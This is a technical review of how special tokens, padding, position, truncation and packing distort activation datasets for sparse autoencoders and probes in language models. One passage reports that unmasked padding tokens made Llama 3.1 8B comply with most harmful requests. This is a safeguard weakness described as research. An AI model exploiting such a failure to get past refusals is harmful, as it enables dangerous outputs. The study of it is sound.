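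Language models mostly avoid the problem because their extreme values tend to occur in only a few rows, which keeps $\mu$ small relative to $\sigma$. Simon and colleagues were able to train full SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried. But they tested only GPT-2, two small Pythia models and two versions of ModernBERT, which together supplied 87 of the 454 combinations. They did not test the Qwen 2.5 or Gemma 3 families, in which other researchers have reported large values at every token.

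SAEs for language models can also have many dead features for other reasons. *Size Doesn't Matter* reports that 61% to 83% of features were dead at three layers of Qwen3 8B when the SAEs were trained without an extra loss term to revive inactive features. Those SAEs started with their offset at the centre of the data, so a large mean is unlikely to be the main cause.

Extreme rows may indirectly contribute to nearly unused features by skewing the mean. In Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B, only about 5,100 of 14,336 features fired on more than roughly one token in a thousand. Removing PC1 raised that number to about 7,600, but almost half the dictionary was still nearly unused.

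### Are dense features real?

Some researchers have treated dense features as a flaw and added penalties to suppress them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that many dense features reflect signals the model uses. They mainly studied the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and called a feature dense if it fired on more than 10% of tokens.

In their central experiment, they trained an SAE on layer 25 of that model, removed all the directions covered by its dense features from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense features, dense features appeared as before. Dense features therefore come from the activations and are not simply an artifact of the training method.

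Many dense features form pairs that point in opposite directions. SAE activations cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens had such a partner.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues also found plausible functions for several groups of dense features. Some track a token's position, which a later section covers. In the last layers, others raise or lower the probability of all next tokens that start with a certain letter, and these made up 20% of the dense features at layer 25. One pair there closely tracks the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions. Removing the pair's direction made the predictions more confident, but much less so when the researchers held RMSNorm's scaling factor fixed. The model thus seems to regulate its confidence through the norm of the residual stream,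 so a feature that tracks this norm can still have a function.

This account and the work on tiles conflict less than they seem to. They largely describe different features. A dense feature fires on at least a tenth of all tokens, whereas the tiles in Llama 3.1 8B fire almost only at BOS. The data also differ, since Gemma Scope was trained without BOS, EOS or padding tokens. Gemma 2 2B is also one of the models in which Delisle and Tan found that the most important features do recur.

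Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that one pair of opposite features consistently reconstructs most of PC1, whatever the dictionary's size or sparsity. Delisle and Tan likewise found two features closely aligned with PC1 in their Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, and these recurred in every run. The two PC1s may be different directions, though. In Delisle and Tan's data, PC1's share of the variance at Gemma 2 2B's middle layer drops from 77% to 15% when special tokens are excluded.

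The retraining experiment can show that a dense feature reflects a real signal in the model, but that signal could be bookkeeping that has nothing to do with the text. Massive activations are also a real part of the activations, and the tiles likewise disappear when researchers remove PC1 before training. The evidence for a function is much better for the letter and confidence features, because they have specific effects on the model's output. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could not interpret the PC1 pair and explained less than half of the dense features overall. They suspect that some of the unexplained features are noisy mixtures of several sparse features.

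## How does padding get into the data?

Unlike extreme rows, padding contamination comes from the recording script, so a correct script can avoid it entirely. A faulty script can save padding rows as if they were text, or let padding change the activations of real tokens. The second problem is harder to notice because every saved row still belongs to a real token.

### A batch of two prompts

Suppose a script processes "The sky is very blue" and "Snow is white" together, with one token per word and no BOS. The tokenizer adds two padding tokens (pads) to the shorter prompt. Right padding puts them after the text, and left padding puts them before it. The attention mask is 1 for real tokens and 0 for pads.

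| Sequence | Index 0 | Index 1 | Index 2 | Index 3 | Index 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer prompt | The | sky | is | very | blue |
| Shorter prompt, right padding | Snow | is | white | pad | pad |
| Its mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shorter prompt, left padding | pad | pad | Snow | is | white |
| Its mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With right padding, the shorter prompt's last real token is at index 2, and rows 3 and 4 are filler. With left padding, its last real token is at index 4, and rows 0 and 1 are filler. Either way, 2 of the 10 rows are filler, but the share grows when lengths differ more. An example in Hugging Face's *Glossary* pads a sentence of 8 tokens to match one of 19, which makes 11 of the 38 rows filler.

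Padding is commonly added on either the left or the right. Scripts that generate text need left padding because the model predicts the next token from the last position, and it was not trained to continue from pad tokens. Hugging Face's *Text generation* shows a model continuing a right-padded "1, 2, 3" with a long string of 3s.

### Why the side matters

When pads are visible to a real token, they take some of its attention. Let $y$ be the output of an attention head for that token without padding, and let $\bar{v}_{\text{pad}}$ be the attention-weighted average of the pads' value vectors. Rearranging a formula from *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) gives the output with visible pads:

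$$y' = (1-\beta)\,y + \beta\,\bar{v}_{\text{pad}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{Z_{\text{pad}}}{Z_{\text{text}} + Z_{\text{pad}}}$$

Here $Z_{\text{text}}$ and $Z_{\text{pad}}$ are the sums of $e^{\text{score}}$ over the real tokens and over the pads, so $\beta$ is the share of attention that goes to padding.

With right padding, the pads come after all the real tokens. The causal mask gives later positions a score of minus infinity, so $\beta$ is zero for every real token at every layer. **Right padding therefore cannot change the real tokens' activations in a causal model, even if the script omits the attention mask.** The interpretability library TransformerLens relies on this. According to its *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), it normally builds no attention mask for right-padded text, but does build one for left-padded text.

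With left padding, only the attention mask keeps $\beta$ at zero. If the mask is missing and a head scores all five tokens equally, "white" gives 40% of its attention to the two pads. The real share could be much higher, because a pad occupies the first position. In Llama models, almost any token in that position becomes an attention sink, so the sink and its massive activations would probably move to the pad. This is an inference from the BOS experiments described earlier, not a direct measurement.

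Even correct left padding moves the extreme rows. If the mask hides the pads, "Snow" can attend only to itself, as it would at the start of an unpadded prompt. In a Llama model, the extreme row is then at index 2, so a filter that drops index 0 removes a pad and leaves the extreme row in.

The filler rows also differ between right and left padding. A right-hand pad can attend to the text before it, so its vector contains some information about the prompt. A masked left-hand pad has no real token to attend to, so its vector depends on how the software handles attention when every available position is masked.

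These rules are specific to causal transformers. In BERT, tokens also attend to later positions, so unmasked padding on either side can change the real tokens' activations. State-space models such as Mamba pass a running state from token to token instead of using attention, so an attention mask alone does not keep left padding out. *Falcon Mamba* (2024) describes a fix that zeroes the hidden states of left padding before and after a layer's convolution step.

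### Five common errors

In Python, index −1 means the last entry of a list, which is why it appears so often in scripts that need the last token. The table applies each error to the example batch:

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| Saving every row | Two filler rows enter the dataset as if they were text |
| Taking index −1 with right padding | The script reads a pad instead of "white" |
| Leaving out the attention mask | With left padding, "Snow", "is" and "white" all get different activations |
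| Counting positions from the first pad with left padding | "Snow" gets position 2 instead of 0 |
| Using EOS as the padding token and filtering by ID | Any real end markers disappear along with the padding |

Reading index −1 is an easy mistake because Hugging Face's Transformers library pads on the right by default, as ManasVardhan and raushan point out in *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*. A prompt yields the correct row when it is the longest in its batch and a filler row otherwise, so shuffling the prompts can change the results. Right-hand pads can attend to the text, so a probe may still perform fairly well on filler rows, and this could hide the bug.

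Padding can get into the data when users leave out the attention mask and expect the library to work it out. In the forum thread *Do automatically generated attention masks ignore padding?*, a user checked the code for BERT and found that it fills in a mask of all ones, which treats every pad as a real token. The reply explains that most models aren't set up to identify the padding token ID. Hugging Face's *Troubleshoot* warns that the hidden states (activations) may be incorrect when padding isn't masked.

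Wrong position numbers can occur even when the mask is correct. In *Batch generation with GPT2*, the developer of a fix explains that GPT-2 used to number the sequence "pad, pad, a, b, c" from 0 to 4, although "a" should have had position 0. The fix computes positions from the mask, but only inside the library's text-generation function. Another user in the *Batch generation with GPT2* thread points out that GPT-2's own code does not do this. Recording scripts usually call the model directly, so they have to supply the positions themselves. A common formula is

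$$\text{position}_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i \le j} m_i - 1\Big)$$

where $m_i$ is the mask value at index $i$. For the mask 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, this gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, and the values at the pads don't matter.

Wrong positions do more damage in some models than in others. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's starting vector, so shifting the positions changes the input of every real token. Hugging Face therefore recommends right padding for GPT-2. Llama models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. Shifting every token by two positions leaves these distances unchanged, so the activations should differ only by rounding.

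Many models have no padding token, so researchers often pad with EOS instead. The token ID then no longer shows whether a row is padding or a real EOS. Zephyr's chat format ends every message with EOS, so filtering by ID would also remove real EOS tokens from the middle of a conversation. If a script also builds its attention mask from token IDs, the model cannot attend to those real EOS tokens, which can change the activations of later tokens.

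The same ambiguity also affects training and input checks. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) avoids using EOS as the padding token because training ignores the loss on padding, so the model would never learn when to stop. In Qwen3, the padding token shares its ID with another special token. ManasVardhan and raushan describe a check that looked only at the last token's ID and wrongly warned users about right padding. They fixed it by using the attention mask.

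The mask-building function in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utilities.tokenize_utils module* treats only the unbroken run of padding IDs at the padded end of a sequence as padding, so it doesn't mask markers in the middle of a conversation. But if a right-padded text ends with a real EOS and EOS is also the padding token, the function still treats that EOS as padding.

### What happens when padding is visible?

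*Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) tested the missing-mask error in ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers put between 1 and 128 pads in front of each prompt and deliberately set the mask to treat them as real tokens. The results therefore show what happens when masking fails, and are not evidence that correctly masked padding changes a model's behaviour, although the paper's broader statements about padding could give that impression.

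The researchers measured the effect on activations by comparing 128 ordinary prompts with and without padding, using cosine similarity averaged over all layers. The similarity fell most in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Qwen 1.8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. They also checked how well the activations of harmful and harmless prompts separated into two groups. The separation became slightly worse in most models, with no clear relationship to the number of pads.

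Answer quality dropped sharply with four or more padding tokens in both Llama 2 models and Qwen 1.8B. Asked "Are you a human?", Llama 2 7B still answered sensibly with four, returned nothing with eight, and produced gibberish with sixteen. The Gemma models kept their quality throughout and sometimes improved.

BOS may explain these differences. Oh and colleagues found that BOS has massive activations at any position in Llama 3 and Gemma 2, but only at the first position in Llama 2. If the pads came before BOS, Llama 2 would have lost its usual sink, while the more robust models could have kept theirs. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* does not test this explanation, which also cannot account for the Qwen results because those models do not normally use a BOS.

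The tests of bias and safety covered only Llama 3.1 8B. On questions about age, the model's bias tended to fall as the number of pads grew. On questions about physical appearance that lacked the information needed to answer them, bias rose as the number of pads increased to 16, then fell. In the safety test, the model refused most of the 200 harmful requests when there were fewer than 32 pads, but complied with 77.5% of them when there were 128.

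Himelstein and colleagues did not compare padding tokens with other meaningless text of the same length, so some of these effects may not be specific to padding. In an activation dataset, a missing mask can change the rows of real words considerably in some models and barely in others, so a script that seemed to work on Gemma could fail on Llama 2.

There is less evidence about properly handled padding, but it suggests little effect. In *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 models for classification and similar tasks with padding on either side. Under causal attention, the 2B model averaged 88.4 with left padding and 88.6 with right padding, and the 9B model averaged 90.6 and 90.4. But fine-tuning could have compensated for small differences in the underlying activations, so the similar scores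 do not prove that the activations were the same.

### A safe rule and a test

To find the last real token, take the last position whose mask value is one:

$$\text{last} = \max\{\,j : m_j = 1\,\}$$

This gives index 2 for "Snow is white" with right padding and index 4 with left padding. A common shortcut, the sum of the mask minus one, works only for right padding. With left padding it also gives index 2, which is "Snow", the first word instead of the last. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (Balogh, 2026) used a mask-based last-token rule to compare GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, which have different padding conventions. For a dataset of all tokens, the equivalent rule is to keep every row whose mask value is one.

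The rule selects the right rows but cannot show whether padding has changed them. You can check this by running each prompt alone without padding and again in a padded batch, then comparing the activations of its real tokens at the layer of interest. They should match apart from small rounding differences. Comparing the tokens one by one is best, because an extreme row could dominate an average over the whole prompt.

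Some difference in a model's outputs is normal even without padding, because the hardware may add numbers in a different order when the batch changes. In *Why do the value of logits change*, a user found that a Llama 3 8B model's logits (the raw scores for the next token) changed when the batch contained several copies of the same prompt. A user in *Output inconsistency when using LLM batch inference compared to single input* saw one score move from 7.28 to 7.53 on a graphics card, while the CPU gave consistent results.

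Repeating one prompt in a batch without padding is a good way to measure the normal variation in its activations. If padding produces much larger differences, something is wrong. Running the test in float32 also helps, because it shrinks rounding errors but not the effect of a missing mask.

In *Bug Report*, atbolsh describes a bug in Gemma 4 12B that appears only at certain padding lengths. atbolsh added between 1 and 64 pads to the left of a prompt with an image, using a correct mask and correct positions. At 12 of the 13 padding lengths tested, the largest change in any next-token score was between about 0.4 and 0.7. With seven pads it was 40, and the model's top prediction became an audio marker. atbolsh later traced the failure to total lengths one above a multiple of 32, and Google reproduced it. Prompts without an image were unaffected. Testing a single padding length would probably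 have missed this bug, so it is worth trying several.

The comparison misses some errors. If an ID filter deletes real EOS tokens, it deletes them whether the prompt runs alone or in a batch, so the remaining rows still match. Counting rows exposes this mistake. Before any deliberate filtering, the number of saved rows should equal the sum of the tokenizer's original mask, provided the tokenizer did not build the mask from IDs.

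## What do position, truncation and packing leave in the data?

A researcher can delete every special token, padding row and extreme row and still predict a token's position fairly well from its activation. Filtering rows can't remove this information, because the activations of ordinary words also encode position. How a script cuts or joins documents also determines which positions and contexts the dataset contains, which affects both what an SAE learns and how well it scores.

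### How well can we read position from an activation?

Delisle and Tan tested this with linear regressions on middle-layer activations of Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. They fitted each regression on some articles and tested it on others. The target was the logarithm of a token's position, so the step from position 10 to 20 counts as much as the step from 50 to 100. The table shows R², the share of the variation that the regression explains:

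| Model | PC1 alone | Whole activation | Activation without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

These regressions include the first position, which makes the task easier. The first token is far from all the others on a logarithmic scale, so just recognizing it would give an R² of about 0.13 in a sequence of 128 tokens, and somewhat more in shorter ones. That probably accounts for most of the R² from PC1 alone, but it can't account for the results in the last column. Even if the first token supplied a fifth of the variation and the regression predicted it perfectly, the lowest of those results (0.68) would still imply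 an R² of about 0.6 among the later positions.

In GPT-2, the obvious source of position information is the position vectors in the model's input. Llama models have no such vectors and must compute position through attention. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly would give the first token a weight of $1/(p+1)$ at position $p$, so the first token's vector would contribute less to the head's output as $p$ grows.

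### Which features track position?

OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, described earlier, had one dense feature for early positions and one for late ones. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues searched for such features systematically in Gemma 2 2B. They ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens through the model and measured each token's activation along each dense feature's direction. They calculated the rank correlation between this value and the token's distance from the start of the text, from the last line break and from the last period. They counted a feature as position-tracking if any of these correlations was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

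Features that track position within a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10 of the model's 26, while those that track position within the whole text appeared throughout. The paragraph features did not react to extra line breaks that the researchers inserted for formatting, so they seem to track real paragraph breaks. These features all come from the Gemma Scope SAEs, whose training data excluded BOS, EOS and padding tokens, so this filtering does not stop a dictionary from learning position features.

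In GPT-2 small, the average activation of SAE features also depends on position. Over the 1,024 positions, it rises and falls about twice in most layers and about four times in layers 1 to 3. This fits GPT-2's position vectors, which trace a spiral with roughly two turns. Zeroing or shuffling those vectors removes the pattern.

The model also uses this positional information. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, traced how a head in GPT-2's third layer attends to the previous token. The head relies on a group of features in the first layer's attention output that collect information from the position vectors. A later head uses the result to continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. Treating position features as noise could therefore hide part of how the model repeats a phrase.

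### How truncation skews a dataset

A short window contains only early positions. If every sequence has 128 tokens, half of the rows have fewer than 64 tokens before them. With 1,024 tokens per sequence, only about 6% do. An SAE fitted to the short windows is trained on few examples of how the model uses long contexts, and none with more than 127 earlier tokens.

The dataset also depends on how a script handles the rest of each document. If it keeps only the first 128 tokens of each article, it collects just titles and introductions. Splitting the article into 128-token windows keeps all the text, but most windows then start in the middle of a passage, and the model processes them without the preceding sentences.

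Short windows also contain more repeated contexts. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, trace this to the causal mask. After a fixed BOS, position 1 can have at most one distinct vector per vocabulary entry, or about 50,000 for GPT-2, while position 2 can have up to about 2.5 billion. In a dataset of ten million sequences, each vector at position 1 would occur at least 200 times on average, and those for common opening words far more often, whereas long contexts almost never repeat exactly.

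An SAE is trained to minimize its average error, and reconstructing the most common vectors well lowers that error most. Dooms and Wilhelm found that in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, many short token sequences were more than a million times as frequent as an arbitrary one. When they fed GPT-2 small single tokens, each after a BOS, a public SAE reconstructed the activations with lower error for more common tokens at all three layers they show.

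They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. At layer 8, 24% of the features did not respond to any single token. Only a minority did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and those features seemed to have more interesting meanings.

Truncation can explain only part of this. Even in a window of 128 tokens, only one row comes directly after BOS, so exact repeats from that position make up less than 1% of the data. Common words are common at every position, and Dooms and Wilhelm argue that a token's vector depends mostly on the last few tokens. They show that GPT-2 vectors computed from the last three tokens have a high cosine similarity to those computed from the full context. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as described earlier, even unrelated words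 can have a high cosine similarity in GPT-2. Longer windows would mean fewer exact repeats, but a dictionary would probably still contain many features for common words.

### The same SAE at three context lengths

Context length can change an SAE's score a great deal even when the SAE itself stays the same. Delisle and Tan took a public SAE for layer 6 of Pythia 160M and tested it on about 100,000 tokens at each of three sequence lengths, without a BOS:

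| Sequence length | Rows included | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content FVU divided by total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | All | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% | 8.07 |
| 128 | All but the first position | 80.0% | 4.0% | 20.3% | 5.01 |
| 512 | All | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% | 2.99 |
| 512 | All but the first position | 55.0% | 8.6% | 19.1% | 2.22 |
| 2,049 | All | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% | 1.49 |
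| 2,049 | All but EOS | 31.6% | 12.2% | 17.8% | 1.46 |

By total FVU, the SAE looks about five times worse at 2,049 tokens than at 128. By content FVU, it looks slightly better. The main reason for the difference is that longer sequences contain a smaller share of extreme rows. In the two-group example from earlier, where a share $p$ of the rows lies at a distance $s$ from the others and the variance in all other directions is $r$, PC1's share $w_1$ follows

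$$\frac{w_1}{1-w_1} \approx \frac{p\,s^2}{r}$$

At 128 tokens, the ratio of PC1's share of the variance to the remaining share is 7.1. If each sequence has the same number of extreme rows regardless of length, this ratio should fall to a quarter of that value at 512 tokens and a sixteenth at 2,049. That predicts PC1 shares of 64% and 31%, close to the measured 67% and 33%.

The small improvement in content FVU is harder to interpret because both length and packing changed. The longest sequences were packed documents, while the shorter ones were separate chunks. The EOS separators hardly mattered, since there were only 22.

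Raising the maximum length has little effect if most texts are short. Delisle and Tan raised the limit from 128 to 512 tokens for separate Wikipedia passages. In GPT-2, this increased the number of tokens by only 31%, and PC1's share of the variance fell only from 96.7% to 95.6%. Researchers should therefore report the distribution of sequence lengths along with the limit.

### One document per sequence, or packing?

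Packing avoids padding, but it cuts documents at arbitrary points. Suppose we pack document A (700 tokens), document B (1,500) and document C (900) into blocks of 1,024 tokens, with an EOS after each document:

| Block | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | All of A, EOS, the first 323 tokens of B |
| 2 | The next 1,024 tokens of B |
| 3 | The last 153 tokens of B, EOS, the first 870 tokens of C |
| 4 | The last 30 tokens of C, EOS, the start of the next document |

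Three of the four blocks start in the middle of a document. In a Llama model without BOS, the first token of each block would have an extreme activation, even if it is a word from the middle of a sentence. The first word of B, at position 701, would usually be an ordinary row. If the script put a BOS before every document, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 would probably produce an extreme row at each BOS. A filter that drops only the first position would then miss most of these rows.

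Unless the script masks attention between the documents in a block, the tokens of C can also attend to the end of B. This affects a head's output as visible padding does, except that the unwanted share of attention goes to real words about another subject. A mask removes this influence but makes the first token of C attend only to itself. In Llama, that token would probably become another extreme row.

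Packing may do little harm for a base model, because developers commonly pack documents during pretraining, so the model has learned to handle unrelated text before an EOS. Chat models are further trained on conversations, and packing several conversations together can give them an input that rarely occurs in use.

### Does packing make SAEs for chat models worse?

In *Breaking the Block* (2025; presented at ICML 2026), Li, Ye and colleagues compared SAEs trained on packed pretraining text, on packed chats and on the same chats processed one at a time, a method they call FAST. They studied seven chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They trained each SAE on about 41 million tokens and used packed blocks of 2,048 tokens.

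The table shows the mean squared error for an SAE with an L1 penalty at layer 18 of Qwen2.5 7B, on chats held out from training. The last column comes from Llama 3.2 3B and shows the share of features whose five strongest examples GPT-4o rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency.

| Training data | Error on special tokens | Error on all tokens | Highly rated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed pretraining text | 36.7 | 4.0 | 7.0% |
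| Packed chats | 2.8 | 2.8 | 10.2% |
| Separate chats | 1.6 | 2.6 | 21.1% |

The abstract compares 0.65 with 5.20, which are the base-2 logarithms of 1.6 and 36.7. Most of that gap comes from switching from pretraining text to packed chats, which cut the error on special tokens by 92%. Separating the chats then cut the remaining error by 45%. Across all tokens, separating the chats reduced the error by only 6%. In Qwen2.5 3B, it raised the overall error of this type of SAE by about 15% at the same layer.

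The gains were often much larger for JumpReLU SAEs, but these are hard to compare. At layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, the JumpReLU SAE's error was about 17,000 times smaller than the L1-penalty SAE's. An SAE that reconstructs its input so precisely probably uses very many features per token, so a lower error does not necessarily mean better features.

The ratings are better evidence for separating chats, because the share of highly rated features doubled with the same source data. In Qwen2.5 3B, 23.5% of the features scored above 3 with separate chats, compared with less than 11% for each packed version. However, Li and colleagues list only one random seed, and five examples per feature is a small sample.

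Sequence length does not explain the results. The limit for separate chats was 8,192 tokens, but 96.6% of the chats had no more than 2,048. Li and colleagues also trained an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and its errors were almost the same as those with the higher limit.

They attribute the harm from packing to attention between unrelated chats, which they say makes training noisier. They measure this by the ratio

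$$\text{GSNR} = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2}{\text{Var}(g)}$$

where $g$ is the gradient, the direction in which a training step changes the SAE. The ratio is high when different batches push the SAE in the same direction. To test the explanation, they put 512 tokens of unrelated text in front of every chat. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.28 at the start of training and from 0.37 to 0.20 at step 100.

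This shows that an unrelated prefix affects training, but the test covers only the very beginning of the about 320,000 steps that the settings imply. The prefix also moves the start of every chat from position 0 to position 512. Li and colleagues treat the unrelated context as the only change, but the change in position could matter just as much.

Packing could matter most in Qwen, which doesn't use a BOS token. When chats stay separate, the marker that opens the first turn is always the first token, so its row is probably extreme and identical across chats. In packed blocks, the marker rarely comes first, so an SAE gets little training on reconstructing that row. Consistent with this, the study found that in Qwen2.5 3B, one feature of the SAE trained on separate chats had an average peak of 248 on this marker, while the next strongest feature stayed below 3.

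When Li and colleagues replaced the activations of Qwen2.5 3B with SAE reconstructions, the model's prediction loss rose by about 40% with packed chats but changed by less than 0.2% with separate ones. A poorly reconstructed first row would also explain this difference. Qwen relies heavily on its extreme rows for attention sinks, so an SAE that reconstructs them poorly could raise the loss this much even if it reconstructs ordinary words reasonably well. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require scoring the first position separately.

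Li and colleagues also used the SAEs to change the models' behaviour. For each special token, they picked the feature with the highest average peak over 1,000 chats and increased its strength while the model answered questions. They reported that moderate increases (15 to 50) made answers more relevant and better organized, while increases above 100 led to repetition and sometimes a switch of language. They used only ten questions, so the improvement is uncertain. Choosing the feature with the highest peak also favours features that reconstruct extreme rows. Even so, the results are a reason not to dismiss activations at turn markers as mere formatting.

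### How to check a dataset

A plot of the median norm at each position shows where the extreme rows are and whether the norm of ordinary rows drifts through the text. Plotting how often each SAE feature fires at each position reveals features that track position. With packed data, it helps to plot these again against the number of tokens since the start of the document. These plots require the script to store each row's position and document number before shuffling. They are also useful before training a probe, because the length of a text can leak into the probe's score (see the next section).

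The second check is to test the SAE at a context length not used in its training. Running longer texts changes the mix of tokens, as in the Pythia test, so it is better to score the same tokens each time. For example, you can run a 64-token passage from the middle of a document with 0, 64, 448 and 1,984 of the tokens that precede it, then compare content FVU and the features that fire. The comparison should exclude extreme rows, including the passage's first token. You can then repeat the test with unrelated prefixes of the same lengths. If the features change with length in the same way under both kinds of prefix, they are probably responding to position rather than to the content of the earlier text.

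## How do these tokens mislead probes?

The pooling rule, which turns the activations of a text's tokens into one score, mainly determines how much a special token or an extreme row affects a probe. With averaging, a probe can detect the length of a text instead of the concept, and a probe on the last token is often applied to a chat marker. But in the published tests described below, most probes still work after researchers control for length, and some chat markers hold useful information about the preceding text.

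### What each pooling rule does with a BOS row

Suppose a text has $n$ tokens with activations $x_0, \dots, x_{n-1}$, and a probe has weights $w$ and an offset $b$. These are the common rules:

| Rule | Score of the text |
|---|---|
| Last token | $w \cdot x_{n-1} + b$ |
| Mean of activations | $w \cdot \big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_p x_p\big) + b$ |
| Mean of scores | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_p \sigma(w \cdot x_p + b)$ |
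| Maximum | $\max_p\,(w \cdot x_p + b)$ |
| Learned attention | $\sum_p a_p\,(w \cdot x_p) + b$, with $a_p = e^{q \cdot x_p} / \sum_i e^{q \cdot x_i}$ |

The last-token rule excludes the BOS row. The last token is often a format token, but a format token that comes after the text can attend to the whole text, so its activation differs between texts.

Averaging the activations over a text's $n$ tokens gives the BOS row a weight of $1/n$. Suppose this row has a norm of 3,000 and is the same in every text. It then contributes a vector of norm 150 to the mean of a 20-token text, and one of norm 75 to the mean of a 40-token text. If the other 19 rows of the shorter text have norms of 45 and unrelated directions, together they contribute a vector of norm only about 10.

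A probe that points along $s$ then gives each text a score of about $3{,}000/n$. With a threshold halfway between 75 and 150, it puts texts of up to 26 tokens in one class and longer texts in the other. If the positive examples tend to be shorter, this probe can score well without using the words. The leak disappears when all texts have the same length, because the contribution is then a constant that the probe's offset can cancel. The contribution also shrinks in long texts, to 7.5 at 400 tokens and 3.75 at 800.

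Some probes simply use the difference between the average activations of the two classes as their direction. If the positive texts have $n_+$ tokens and the negative ones $n_-$, this direction is

$$\mu_+ - \mu_- = s\left(\frac{1}{n_+} - \frac{1}{n_-}\right) + \text{difference from the other tokens}$$

For lengths of 20 and 40, the first term has a norm of 75 and could easily dominate. Logistic regression can learn to ignore $s$, but the usual penalty on large weights makes this less likely. A weight of only 1/75 along $s$ changes the score by one, so the probe can use length with little penalty.

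Format tokens that are constant across chats leak length in the same way, but much less if their norms are ordinary. Punctuation and line breaks often have ordinary norms. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found a median size of 0.71 at these boundary tokens and 0.73 at content tokens in the dimensions that hold massive activations.

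Averaging raw scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation, because both steps are linear. The version in the table maps each score to between 0 and 1 before averaging, so a BOS row can add at most 0.05 to the score of a 20-token text and 0.025 to that of a 40-token text.

When a text's score is the maximum over its rows, one row can determine the result. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about ±1/64 with any given vector. An ordinary row of norm 45 then scores about ±0.7, and the extreme BOS row about ±47. If the BOS score is positive, it is the highest in every text, so all texts get the same score.

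Training can prevent this, but a direction learned at one position may fail when a researcher applies it to all tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token, then scored each text by its highest-scoring token. This did worse than scoring only the last token in all six cases. BOS probably wasn't the main cause. If it had always been the highest-scoring token, every text would have received the same score and the result would have been 0.5, but the largest drop was only 0.10.

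Even without extreme rows, the maximum token score tends to rise with text length, because a longer text has more chances of a high score. If token scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected maximum is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean for 20 tokens and 2.16 for 40.

Learned attention pooling can give BOS a weight near zero, which would solve the problem. But the weights grow exponentially with $q \cdot x_p$, so without normalization an untrained query vector $q$ may give BOS nearly all the weight. The output is then almost the same for every text, and the probe gets little signal to learn from.

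### How much do real probes depend on length?

Researchers usually score these probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Several recent studies compared their probes with baselines that use only length. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detects responses with unsupported content and controls for length by comparing only responses in the same tenth of the length distribution. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts whether a model's code will work and subtracts the part of each activation that prompt length predicts. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) probes for specious methodology in sources and removes the direction that best predicts length.

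| Study | Length alone | Full probe | Probe with length controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grounding Probes* | 0.664 | 0.894 | 0.881 |
| *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* | 0.657 | 0.881 | 0.842 |
| *Trust, but Don't Verify* | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Length clearly helps in the last case, though its length-only score comes from tests within each subject area, while the other two scores come from tests across areas. All three probes still work reasonably well without length.

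Other signals depend on length much more. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3 8B's answers to math problems to gauge the model's confidence. The count's AUROC fell from 0.807 to 0.474 after the researchers removed the effect of output length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated methods of detecting hallucinations.

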